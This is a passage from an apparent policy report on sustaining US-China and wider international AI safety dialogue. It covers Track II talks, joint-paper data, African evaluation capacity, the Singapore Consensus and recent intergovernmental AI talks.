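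The last sign is a draft statement too vague to act on. This happens at official meetings too. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises a leaked draft from the 2025 summit as "vague" and "fluffy", without firm commitments. The group can ask of each sentence in a draft who would have to do what, and how an outsider would know whether they had done it. The London request for mandatory screening of DNA orders passes this test, but the Beijing line about undue power does not. If nothing in the draft passes by the last afternoon, the participants can publish a short readout of the questions they discussed and use the remaining hours to decide who will write a better draft and by when.

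## Keeping contact going between meetings

After a meeting, participants go back to jobs that don't pay them to write to researchers in other countries. They have to fit the draft they promised to finish around their ordinary work, and it often stays unfinished unless somebody has time to remind them.

### Why contact lapses

Contact lapses between meetings partly because of how funders pay for dialogue. A conference grant covers flights, rooms and interpreters, and ends soon after the last invoice. If it includes no salary for the following months, the organiser moves on to whatever the next grant pays for.

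People also change jobs and take their contacts with them. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, left Brookings to run the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. He stayed in the dialogue, but someone who joins a ministry or a cautious company may have to drop out.

Political shocks do the most harm to contact that depends on politicians. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 student prize essay, gives the example of climate cooperation, which relied on sponsorship from national leaders and shrank when they withdrew it. Private foundations pay for much of the contact on AI, so a new president cannot simply cancel it. However, private money does not protect a group from visa refusals or travel restrictions.

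The essay also argues that personal ties would keep cooperation going if any single channel closed. Its main examples are five people who worked at or were affiliated with one Oxford research centre, and only one, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, now works in China. Such a network may connect British and American institutions with each other better than with Chinese ones. The policy talks have a similar weakness, since Xiao Qian of Tsinghua belongs to both of the long-running series described below.

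### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The talks on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have continued through a pandemic and two changes of American president. In Brookings' public webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), members of both teams explained how. Xiao traced the series to a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2019. Brookings staff then asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister whether the two countries could hold their own dialogue, and the first round took place that October. Meserole said the Americans were worried about an arms race in which each country builds up its military AI because the other does, at a time when the two sides had few ways to discuss it.

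For the first few years the teams published nothing about the talks, which took some pressure off the participants. Before the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos on how each understood a subject. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If a country believes that its rival is unaware of these failures and is rushing ahead, it has a reason to cut corners too. A memo from the rival describing the same failures weakens that reason.

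The group also used invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who wrote many of them, began with short hypothetical cases. Her first attempt included nuclear weapons, though she had not been sure the group was ready to discuss them. Once members could meet in person, they played crisis games in mixed teams, so Americans and Chinese had to work out together how to stop an AI system's mistake from escalating. Schneider wrote the cases so that either country could have caused the accident. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and she found that the differences between their choices showed what each considered most dangerous. Unlike a prepared speech, writing a memo, a scenario or a definition also gives members something to do between rounds.

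The pandemic forced the talks online within months of the first round. Meserole said it helped greatly that members had already met in person, because dinners and side conversations had built trust. Politics was a more lasting problem. Xiao said new sanctions made the discussions harder, and she admitted that tension between the two countries had limited the group's progress. Dong Ting of Tsinghua, who joined in 2023 through the working group on terminology, recalled that defining terms gave the two sides something to talk about when more substantive dialogue had become difficult.

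Xiao gave three reasons why the series had lasted. Both teams thought the subject extremely important, and both thought the United States and China in particular had to discuss it. They also had an encouraging precedent in the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks. These reasons would apply to almost any American-Chinese dialogue on AI, including one that lapsed, so they do not explain much about why this one continued.

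Practical arrangements probably mattered more. Two foundations kept funding the series, and each side had an institution responsible for the next round. Xiao also described a Chinese pool of more than 20 experts who do not all attend every round but meet among themselves in between, so losing one member does less damage. But these accounts come from participants in a successful series. Few people write in as much detail about failed ones, so it is hard to tell which arrangements were essential.

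The teams have held a round about every six months, and the most recent ones built on each other. In Munich in February 2025, nearly 40 members discussed more than 20 terms and how to sort AI risks into levels, and a policy director from Anthropic chaired one session (CISS, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, 2025). Nine months later in Dubai, more than 30 members applied the levels to specific cases and ran exercises on non-state groups and on AI systems that behave inconsistently (CISS, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, 2025). More than 40 members returned to Munich in February 2026, where they discussed risk levels for the third time and continued a discussion from Dubai about the meaning of "loss of control" (CISS, 2026). Some members have also written together.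 *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, for example, has authors from both delegations, including Sisson.

Holding three meetings on risk levels fits Ryan Hass's description of progress as "very jagged", even if it may seem slow. On Brookings' podcast in 2026, he advised people to expect the same pattern from the official talks between the two governments. He did not say which rounds had gone well, so outsiders cannot check his description against the record.

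His account suggests that a funder who judged the series on one disappointing round might have closed it too early, but the organiser of a useless series could also ask for patience. Funders and organisers could agree at the start when to review a series, say after the fourth round, and what the members should have produced by then. For Brookings and Tsinghua, a reasonable test would have been whether both teams had discussed a set of definitions, even if they had not published it.

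### The digital economy dialogue

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams publish separate definitions for readers to compare. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund instead ask their delegations to agree on one text. The eighth round of the two organizations' digital economy dialogue took place in October 2025, a year after the seventh, and covered AI, semiconductors and wireless networks.

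The delegations agreed that tariffs and export controls had hurt both economies and that complete separation would be "unbearable". On AI, they made several recommendations to their governments:

- Neither country should carry out cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.
- The governments should start talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on making their methods of testing models compatible. The delegations thought this more realistic in the near term than uniform standards.
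- Leading laboratories and safety experts should hold a separate high-level dialogue on loss of control, protected from the ups and downs of the wider relationship.
- Researchers should consider joint work on AI for less sensitive fields such as healthcare.

They also asked the United States to consider making it easier for Chinese AI and semiconductor scholars to get visas for conferences. They wanted named contacts and working arrangements that would survive changes of government. They suggested a separate dialogue on commercial AI and bringing more AI companies into the discussions.

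The published version of the agreement has no signatures, but it lists the members of the two delegations, eight Americans and at least twice as many Chinese. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former Director of National Intelligence, led the Americans, and Xu Lin, the chairman of the Green Fund, led the Chinese. The American members came from think tanks, universities, consulting, investment, insurance and a technology trade association, and none listed a post at a company that builds frontier models. The recommendation on loss of control therefore came mostly from experts on trade and technology policy, and the laboratories it would involve had not agreed to take part.

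A yearly text helps keep a group together because it sets a deadline and gives members a reason to read each other's drafts. Members could also use it to check their own record. The 2025 text reviews what the two governments did in the past year, but not whether anyone acted on the group's earlier recommendations. A page on that would help funders and make the delegations think harder about how many recommendations to make.

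### What joint papers show

People writing a paper together have to stay in touch for months. Bucknall and colleagues used co-authorship to measure contact between American AI safety researchers and those in other countries. They took data from the Country Activity Tracker of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University, and calculated how often each year's AI safety papers from American organisations had co-authors at organisations abroad. China overtook Britain as the most common partner in 2017 and was still first in 2022, the last year with complete data. Even so, a large majority of the papers had no foreign co-authors.

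China could have stayed first in the ranking while the share of papers with a Chinese co-author fell, as long as no other country overtook it. A paper with American, Chinese and British authors counts once for China and once for Britain, so adding the national figures together would count it twice. The count uses authors' institutions, not their nationalities, so it leaves out papers that a Chinese citizen at Stanford writes with an American colleague. The data end before most of the legal and political changes of 2025 and 2026.

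Growth in joint American-Chinese papers across AI research as a whole had already slowed by 2021. ETO found that these papers increased by about 3 per cent between 2020 and 2021, while a Japanese government analysis found that the two countries' joint papers in all fields fell by 5 per cent. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites a Stanford estimate that their AI collaboration grew by 2.1 per cent that year, the lowest rate since 2010. It also finds that international collaboration made up a smaller share of machine-learning research in 2024 than in 2020, and connects this with a decline in work between China and the United States. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications. They place the peak of international collaboration in 2017–2021 and call 2022–2025 a "strategic bifurcation".

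The most recent count, in Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, covers a single conference. Knight used an OpenAI coding tool to look for collaboration between American and Chinese laboratories, and found it in 141 of the 5,290 papers in 2025 and 134 of 4,497 the year before. The number of joint papers rose by 5 per cent, but their share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent. A change that small between two years is not a trend, and errors in the automated search could account for it. The sanctions dispute of March 2026 may have a larger effect on the figures for that year's conference.

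The number and share of joint papers can move in opposite directions because Chinese research has grown so fast. If both countries publish more papers, some increase in joint papers is expected by chance. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, corrected for this by comparing the actual links between countries with randomly generated ones. On that measure, the United States and China have long been moving apart, both in writing papers together and in citing each other's work. This is compatible with China being America's largest partner, because two very large research communities can write many papers together but still far fewer than their size would predict.

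The reasons for the change are less certain. Zhang and colleagues think that politics and industrial policy increasingly shape who works with whom. The study of AI subfields also attributes the change to political tension and treats the slower growth in the Stanford figures as confirmation, although a slowdown alone does not show its cause. Evidence from other fields suggests that AI rivalry is not the whole cause. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* puts the turning point for a wide range of critical technologies in 2019, and Scientific American reports that the share of all Chinese papers with American co-authors peaked in 2017. Both dates come before the pandemic and the American visa proclamation of May 2020, so neither event can have started the decline, though they may have deepened it. China's own growth is another likely cause, because Chinese researchers now have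 many more qualified partners at home.

Conveners can't learn much from these totals about whether dialogue is working. Many joint papers come from former students and their supervisors, or from branches of the same company, and would exist without any dialogue. Safety research is also a small field, so ten new partnerships would matter a great deal but hardly change the national totals.

### Choosing ways to stay in touch

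The table compares the main ways to keep people in contact between meetings. The costs are rough judgements.

| Means of contact | Cost | Why it may last | What may end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper | Low, mostly researchers' time | The authors need each other to finish it | Publication, or a student's graduation |
| Shared test set | Medium, because somebody has to maintain it | Each new model is a reason to run the tests again | The maintainer leaves, or developers train models on the answers |
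| Visiting post | High, often a year's salary | Daily contact can lead to years of joint work | A visa refusal, or suspicion at home |
| Large conference | Medium for each visitor, low for the convener | It takes place every year anyway | A boycott or travel restrictions |
| Online seminar | Low | A fixed date each month | Falling attendance |
| Concordia AI's forum at the World AI Conference | Medium for foreign visitors, low for the convener | It takes place yearly in Shanghai, so Chinese guests need no exit approval | Concordia AI or the conference drops it |

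Visiting posts create the strongest ties but are the easiest to disrupt. They put the most pressure on the visitor, who may face questions about loyalty in both countries. A shared test set is less personal and probably more durable, because work can continue after one researcher leaves. It also suits the call by the digital economy delegations for compatible testing methods. The partners need to agree on who will pay to maintain the test set after the first results, since a test that nobody updates soon stops being useful.

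Large conferences bring together far more people than any dialogue. NeurIPS had roughly 25,000 attendees in 2025, and Tsinghua was the most common author affiliation on accepted papers, according to KrASIA. But two people who ought to meet can easily miss each other in the crowd. For the price of a dinner, a convener can bring together ten safety researchers who are already in town. Concordia AI's forum could serve the same purpose in Shanghai. Concordia AI also hosted it in 2024 and 2025, according to China Focus, so visitors can reasonably plan for it each summer. But a convener who relies on it depends on one organisation for both introductions and continuity.

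Meserole's experience suggests that online seminars work better for people who already know each other. A new group could meet once in person, give each pair or small team a task, and then hold short monthly calls about the work. The calls need a named coordinator on each side, with a deputy who also knows the members. While relations are good, the coordinators should agree on what work will continue if the next meeting is cancelled. A glossary or a comparison of published tests is a good choice because members can work on it without travelling.

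Suppose a two-day meeting for 40 people costs $3,000 per person, or $120,000. Instead of paying for a second meeting, a funder could spend the same amount on a half-time coordinator for a year at $60,000 and four small research grants of $15,000 each. The coordinator and grants would probably produce more contact if the members already know each other. If half of them are new, the second meeting may be the better use of the money.

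### Measures a funder could use

Attendance is a poor measure of a network. CISS reports between 30 and just over 40 members at recent rounds, but they could be the same people each time or a mostly new group. Other measures are more informative, though each has a weakness.

- Repeat attendance. The funder can ask what share of the people at one meeting had attended the last. Judging by signatures, it was 46 per cent for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. A high figure may only mean that the group has become a closed circle. A low one may mean that members could not get permission to travel, so the organiser should count separately those who wanted to come but couldn't.
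- Contact that the convener did not arrange. Every six months, the organiser can ask members how many people in the other country they have worked with or consulted on their own initiative. Members may exaggerate because they know what the funder hopes to hear. A list of names could also harm a Chinese participant if it leaked, or attract a congressional inquiry in the United States. It is safer to ask only for numbers.
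- Joint outputs. Papers, test results and definitions are easy to count and hard to invent. But a target for papers encourages trivial ones, and it ignores a private conversation that changed how a laboratory tests its models. Some authors would also have worked together anyway. It is more revealing to count the pairs who first met through the series and later began a second project without a grant from the convener.
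- Dependence on one person. Imagine a group with 20 working relationships across the border, 12 of which involve the same professor. If she retires, only 8 remain, a loss of 60 per cent. This calculation requires the names that the organiser should avoid collecting, so a rough estimate will have to do. It also treats all relationships as equal, when the professor's may be the ones that give the group access to officials.

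Before the first meeting, funders should choose their measures and ask for a baseline, because some participants will already know each other. They should ask again in any year when a meeting is cancelled. If members kept working together that year, that is better evidence of a lasting network than full attendance at a well-paid conference.

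## Working with research communities outside the United States and China

A researcher in Nairobi, Montevideo or Jakarta can usually talk to Americans about AI without asking a security agency for permission. The obstacles are more practical: flights cost too much, consulates refuse visas, and able students move to London or San Francisco. If a joint project starts, the Americans may already have chosen the subject and written the test.

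Europeans have fewer of these problems. Britain, France and the European Union all have public bodies that test advanced models, and the EU's AI Act allows its AI Office to demand information from companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe. But most of the leading models are American or Chinese, so Europeans also depend on access that a foreign company or government can withdraw. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 to comply with an American order, British users lost access to them too.

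### Travel and visas

The United States refused 64 per cent of student visa applications from Africa in 2025 and 41 per cent of those from Asia, but only 9 per cent from Europe, according to ICEF Monitor (2026). BUILA's *US visa refusals hit decade high* adds that President Trump's travel ban of June 2025 stopped new student visas for citizens of 19 countries, more than half of them African. Refusal rates may differ for the visitor visas that workshop guests normally use. Applicants in some countries can also wait more than two years for a US visa interview, according to *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025), a record of discussions at a research symposium.

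Moving the meeting to Europe may not solve visa problems. AFP's *African, Asian experts denied EU visas for major midwives summit* (2026) reports that several African and Asian specialists could not get visas for the world midwifery congress in Portugal.

Travelling to distant conferences is expensive even for researchers who need no help with visas. *The Future of Software Engineering Conferences* (2026) puts early registration for one leading conference and a two-day event beside it at $1,280, and flights from New Zealand to the United States at more than 3,000 New Zealand dollars. At the paper's exchange rate, a New Zealander would spend about $3,000, before the hotel, to attend an American conference with that registration fee. New Zealand is a rich country, but for an African academic, a conference elsewhere in Africa can cost more than several months' salary, according to the Institute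 of Mathematical Statistics.

Organisers can give participants more time to get visas by selecting them earlier. *One Attempt at Building an Inclusive & Accessible Hybrid Astronomy Conference* (2026) reports that a 2025 conference announced its dates several months ahead but chose its speakers only about two months before it began, and almost everyone who needed a visa failed to get one in time. *Bringing together African & European research communities with an inclusive astronomy conference* (2024) describes another meeting, whose organisers sent offers about six months ahead. They helped some people with the visa forms and bought tickets for the participants they were funding before the visas arrived, because fares would otherwise have become unaffordable. Even so, one visa came only two days before travel. Participants also had to pay for visas and insurance themselves and claim the money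 back, and some had to travel to a consulate more than once. An AI safety organiser could also send offers about six months ahead, and pay those costs in advance.

Some people never hear of the event. In *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025), students and professionals in five countries named limited awareness as a major obstacle to AI training, along with money and weak infrastructure. An organiser who recruits only through friends in Oxford or Berkeley makes the lack of awareness worse.

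### Computing power, models and language

Only 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power, according to a 2024 figure from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure in a study of 12 African projects that tested AI systems or examined ways of testing them.

The computing power a project needs depends on the task. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group that works on speech recognition, used about 20 hours of processing on high-end chips for one experiment, which would have cost about $60 at $3 an hour. A team led from Barcelona used a single consumer graphics card to analyse fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. Ten African clinicians and researchers were credited as co-authors for collecting the images, but a shortage of hardware can't explain why none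 of them helped to design or analyse the study.

Lasting access is harder to get. AfroBench, a set of tests in 64 African languages, ran on free credits from two companies, and a similar project called IrokoBench relied on five short-term sources. Adan and colleagues found no benchmarking project with computing power secured beyond its current work, so none could count on repeating its tests when a new model came out. None documented access to a company's closed model before release either, so their results arrived after the company had decided to release it.

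The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that new computing infrastructure in poorer countries might go unused for lack of skilled people. Funders should therefore ask who will run the machines before paying for them.

Relying on English causes technical problems as well as social ones. AfroBench adapted many of its tasks from English, so a low score may reflect a poor adaptation rather than a weak model. In 2025, government institutes jointly tested AI agents and scored the results with automated judges, which were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In an earlier joint test, models answering in Kiswahili sometimes gave a disclaimer and then part of a set of harmful instructions. An American team that tests only in English would miss these failures. Companies also charge in dollars, and processing the same amount of useful text costs more in many African languages.

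### Which harms come first

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) prioritize different dangers from those usually emphasized in San Francisco. They start with threats to elections and human rights, followed by lost jobs, dependence on foreign technology and the environmental costs of AI. Their examples are events that have already happened. In one, a group used ChatGPT to write comments and articles aimed at influencing Ghana's presidential election, and OpenAI banned its accounts.

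Some of the harms of AI come from governments. Police in Uganda said that facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists fear that the authorities will use the cameras against the opposition. If an American group chooses a ministry as its local partner, critics in that country may see the ministry as a source of these harms.

The difference is mainly in which risks come first. Segun and colleagues include existential risks in their definition of AI safety, and they divide the dangers into immediate and remote ones without dismissing either. They also describe what American and Chinese companies do in Africa as something like a "digital land grab", so a visitor from Washington who wants to talk about Chinese influence should expect questions about American influence too.

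They found that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. They also wrote that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, although Kenya had joined the international network of such institutes in 2024. Adan and colleagues write that the Kenyan institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own. Perhaps the two papers use different standards for what counts as an institute.

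They propose a five-point plan: policy that protects the most vulnerable people, an African AI safety institute, public education, an early warning system that includes tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety. The testing is the easiest part for a foreign safety group to join, because the same Kiswahili test can be used to check whether a model helps with fraud and with weapons. Adan and Wiaterek helped to write both papers, so agreement between the papers is not independent evidence of African opinion.

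### Who sets the agenda

Adan and colleagues distinguish control over the design of a test (what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score the answers) from control over the money, computers and models needed to run it. Outsiders often confuse the two. The table gives their judgement of the projects that ran models and had African evaluators.

| Project | Who designed the test | Who controlled the resources | African participants' independence |
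|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes' multilingual test, 2025 | Institutes outside Africa, led by Singapore | Singapore | None |
| Government institutes' agent test, 2025 | Kenya in part | Institutes outside Africa | Minimal |
| Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | African researchers | Outside providers, mainly through credits | Partial |
| Lelapa AI's language model | African researchers | Shared, with Microsoft credits | Partial |
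| Sunbird AI | African researchers | Sunbird, with a foundation grant | High |
| SAfriSenti | African researchers | The researchers, with university hardware | High |

The researchers admit that the pattern follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test. It also rests on very few cases. Funders can still learn from the contrast between credits and grants. A company can withdraw its credits, so a researcher who depends on them may hesitate to embarrass the company. Sunbird's grant from the Hewlett Foundation left Sunbird in charge until the money ran out.

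Fellowships in Britain or the United States give visiting researchers supervision, colleagues and sometimes better access to models. The host chooses whom to admit and usually which subjects to offer. Some of this work still benefits research communities elsewhere. Sumaya Nur Adan, who is at Oxford, wrote the study of African evaluation with colleagues at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. But the *International AI Safety Report* expected AI talent to become more concentrated, because the United States, China, Britain and other European countries were recruiting faster and some offered immigration routes. A programme that wants its fellows to go home could pay for a second year in their home countries, since fellows with no job to return to have good reason to stay abroad.

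Local organisations can choose their own subjects if the grant allows it. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers to work on risks from advanced AI, and Cecil Abungu, who has led it, co-wrote the African agenda. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, held a panel in October 2025 on how AI could increase biological risks in Asia, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Neither example shows that the work changed a policy. The main complaint about this approach is that grants are too short. All 12 African projects depended on temporary resources, and Adan and colleagues argue that a group can't follow models through successive updates with such resources. They ask for multi-year funding, dedicated computing power and local control over priorities.

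Regional conferences reach far more people. African researchers have run the Deep Learning Indaba since 2017, moving it between countries, and Latin American researchers held the first Khipu meeting in Montevideo in 2019. Organisers from the region choose the programme, and most participants don't have to wait for an American visa. Masakhane, the community of African language researchers behind Uhura and AfroBench, formed around the Indaba. Both conferences are mainly about machine learning, so a safety group could run a workshop as a guest but could not expect to set the theme. Both have also relied on sponsorship from large technology companies. That is a reason for a foundation to offer money as well, though it doesn't mean that sponsors control the programme.

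In networks between governments, the institutes that lead a test also tend to run it. In the February 2025 multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform, and Kenya labelled and analysed the Kiswahili answers. By July, Kenya's staff were writing new tasks about a local concern (fraud, phishing and impersonation) for an international test, but the leading institute ran the tasks and supplied the scoring method.

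Poverty does not fully explain this, because Canada, like Kenya, is not recorded as having run a model in any of the three published exercises, while Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office all are. The documents do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant direct access to the models, the right to publish and the lead on at least one part of the exercise. An American group could adopt the same terms in a small project without waiting for governments.

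### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has used its position between the United States and China to bring together researchers from both countries and elsewhere. Its government held a one-day scientific meeting on 26 April 2025, two months after the AI summit in Paris. Max Tegmark of MIT, who helped plan the meeting, told Euronews (2025) that the summit had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

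*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a conference that more than 100 people from 11 countries attended. Its contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and about 15 people who list posts at Chinese institutions, among them Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The US government had added the Beijing Academy to its Entity List, which restricts exports, a month before the conference.

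Eight scientists formed the planning committee, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin. They prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen other research agendas, some of them from companies. Every participant received the draft, and the writers revised it several times after written comments and in-person discussion. They describe the result as a synthesis of points on which there was "broad consensus". The contributors took part as individuals, and nobody voted on the text clause by clause, so readers can't tell who disagreed with what.

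The text covers only technical research on general-purpose AI and leaves out policy. It sorts the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Within these it looks for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would gain from sharing even with competitors. The writers compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about air safety. They name three main areas:

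- some methods of verification
- standards for managing risk
- some evaluations of risk, including agreed thresholds for when a risk demands action.

The Singapore list relies on the work of Bucknall and colleagues on cooperation between rivals, so it does not independently support their conclusions. It also includes less warning about exposing secrets. Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations as moderately likely to do so, and a reader who knew only the Singapore text might bring more sensitive material to a meeting than is wise.

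The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. Andrew Yao, Zhou Bowen and Brian Tse joined the steering committee. The contributors now included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei as well as the five American companies. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have never had such a mix among their signatories. Companies may be more willing to let their engineers comment on a research agenda than sign a demand for regulation.

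The new edition keeps the three areas of mutual interest and adds a section on how society can prepare for failures and misuse, along with a companion report on AI agents. It also treats the misuse of open models as a shared international problem, even though several Chinese contributors work for organizations that release such models. Other updates address harms that have already occurred, such as AI-generated sexual abuse images and damage to users' mental health.

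The list of contributors has also widened slightly. In 2025, one contributor listed a position in Chile and none listed one in Africa or India. The 2026 contributors included an official of India's IT ministry, members of AI Safety Asia and the UNDP, and Stephanie Kasaon, a co-author of the African agenda.

Singapore has a commercial interest in hosting. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, called safety a "vital aspect of our value proposition" in the country's effort to attract AI companies and researchers. This interest may make the series more durable, since the government would benefit even in a year when the scientists agreed on little. Teo also mentioned offers of funding for research projects on the list, without giving amounts. A joint American-Chinese project funded this way would be much better evidence of success than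 another edition of the series.

### What researchers can do through the wider bodies

Few researchers can influence a summit declaration, but several international bodies offer them something more practical.

- The International AI Safety Report reviews published evidence, so a researcher can contribute by publishing good evidence, or by serving as a writer or reviewer. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) reported that scientists from 30 countries had contributed to the interim edition. The 2025 edition warned that visas and expensive journals keep qualified people in poorer countries from presenting and publishing their work. The evidence available to its writers therefore has the same gap.
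- The network of AI safety institutes is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name after talks in San Diego in late 2025, when Britain became coordinator. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network has since finished its first guide for outside evaluators, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting the best performance out of a model. The French institute has also published advice for testers with little money: decide which decision the test should inform, then start with light tests. The network has met beside large machine-learning conferences, where researchers can approach its staff. It has ten members, none of them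 in Latin America, and neither India nor China belongs.
- The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 gave researchers a place to present work to officials from countries that rarely attend specialist safety meetings. One session, summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), brought together Singapore, Malaysia, the World Bank and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The head of the OECD said that 25 organisations in nine countries had reported on their safety practices under a voluntary code. A researcher with no access to a frontier model can still compare what such reports contain. At another session, described in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, a panel on the new International AI Safety Report discussed jobs and manipulation as well as cyberattacks and biosecurity.
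- The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without telling governments what to do. The Dialogue is for governments and other interested groups. Teo said that the UNDP was working with Singapore's government and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a local group, to connect the scientific exchange with it. A small organisation could reach the UN more easily through a partner like that than by sending its own delegation.
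- China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization is the least defined. When China announced the plan in July 2025, it gave Shanghai as the tentative headquarters and named three goals: cooperation on innovation, wider access to AI and better coordination of governance. A Chinese vice foreign minister invited other countries to help design it at a meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations, as Concordia AI reported. Details were still sparse that autumn. An American researcher should find out whether it has a scientific programme, and what it would require of participants, before planning around it.

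### Two countries or all of them

Edelman told Brookings in July 2026 that talks between the United States and China would probably stay at the forefront, because those two countries have the most to gain and lose. He argued that if national governments have trouble keeping up with AI, international organisations may have even more. He also pointed out that "intergovernmental" usually means that companies and civil society are not invited. Talks among more governments could therefore still leave out the people who build AI and those who study its harms.

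At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. China supports a central role for the UN, according to Concordia AI. Organisers may therefore lose American participants if they insist on a UN process, but avoiding one may offend many of the countries that China courts.

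The complaint that other countries only receive the rules is still justified. If Washington and Beijing agree on a format for testing models, developers in both countries will have a reason to use it everywhere, and a regulator in Nairobi will probably inherit it. Teo told the scientists in Singapore that smaller countries "should not merely be passive consumers" of technology from elsewhere. The unreliable scores in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu suggest a technical reason to listen to her, because the people most likely to notice the errors had little control over the scoring.

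Whether to include other countries should depend on the subject. A warning that one country's AI agent has attacked the other's power grid has to pass between the two governments quickly, and thirty more participants would slow the design of a system for sending it. Common tests, definitions of harm and rules on open models are less urgent and affect more countries. An American-Chinese group working on a test could send the draft to teams in Kenya, India and Brazil before settling the scoring method, and pay them to run it in their own languages on open models. It should agree beforehand to publish their objections. This would cost more than inviting one African guest to the final session, but it would let the teams respond while the test can still be changed.

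## Carrying ideas to governments and tracing their effect

A definition or testing method that experts develop together has little effect until an official, a company or a standards body adopts it. Officials have offered few opportunities for this. By late November 2026, the American and Chinese governments had confirmed only two sessions on AI below the presidential level, more than two years apart.

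### The official record since 2024

At a meeting in California in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI, and their governments held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. McGuire contrasts American technical experts with Chinese diplomats preoccupied with export controls. All three leaders were policy officials, so this contrast must refer to the people they brought. Even so, it slightly oversimplifies, because the Chinese foreign ministry also listed participants from the science ministry, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. Afterwards the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign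 ministry said it had protested against American restrictions. Neither government announced a second session.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment still allows either military to use AI to look for signs of an attack or to recommend a response, and neither can check what the other does.

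The governments then held no formal talks on AI until after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, and different officials led the talks when they resumed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September to discuss trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations. It was the eighth round of those consultations, and most of the other results the ministry mentioned concerned tariffs and investment.

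Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. They agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel through which either government can warn the other of a serious AI incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". But the Chinese foreign ministry called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The difference could matter because an American official might think that "super intelligence" covers only the most advanced models, while a Chinese official might expect a warning about any AI system, including a fairly simple military one.

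China also avoided presenting the dialogue as a substitute for wider talks. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman welcomed exchanges with Washington but repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

### What Shenzhen produced

Bessent raised expectations for the presidents' next meeting in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times reports that he expected the two governments to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

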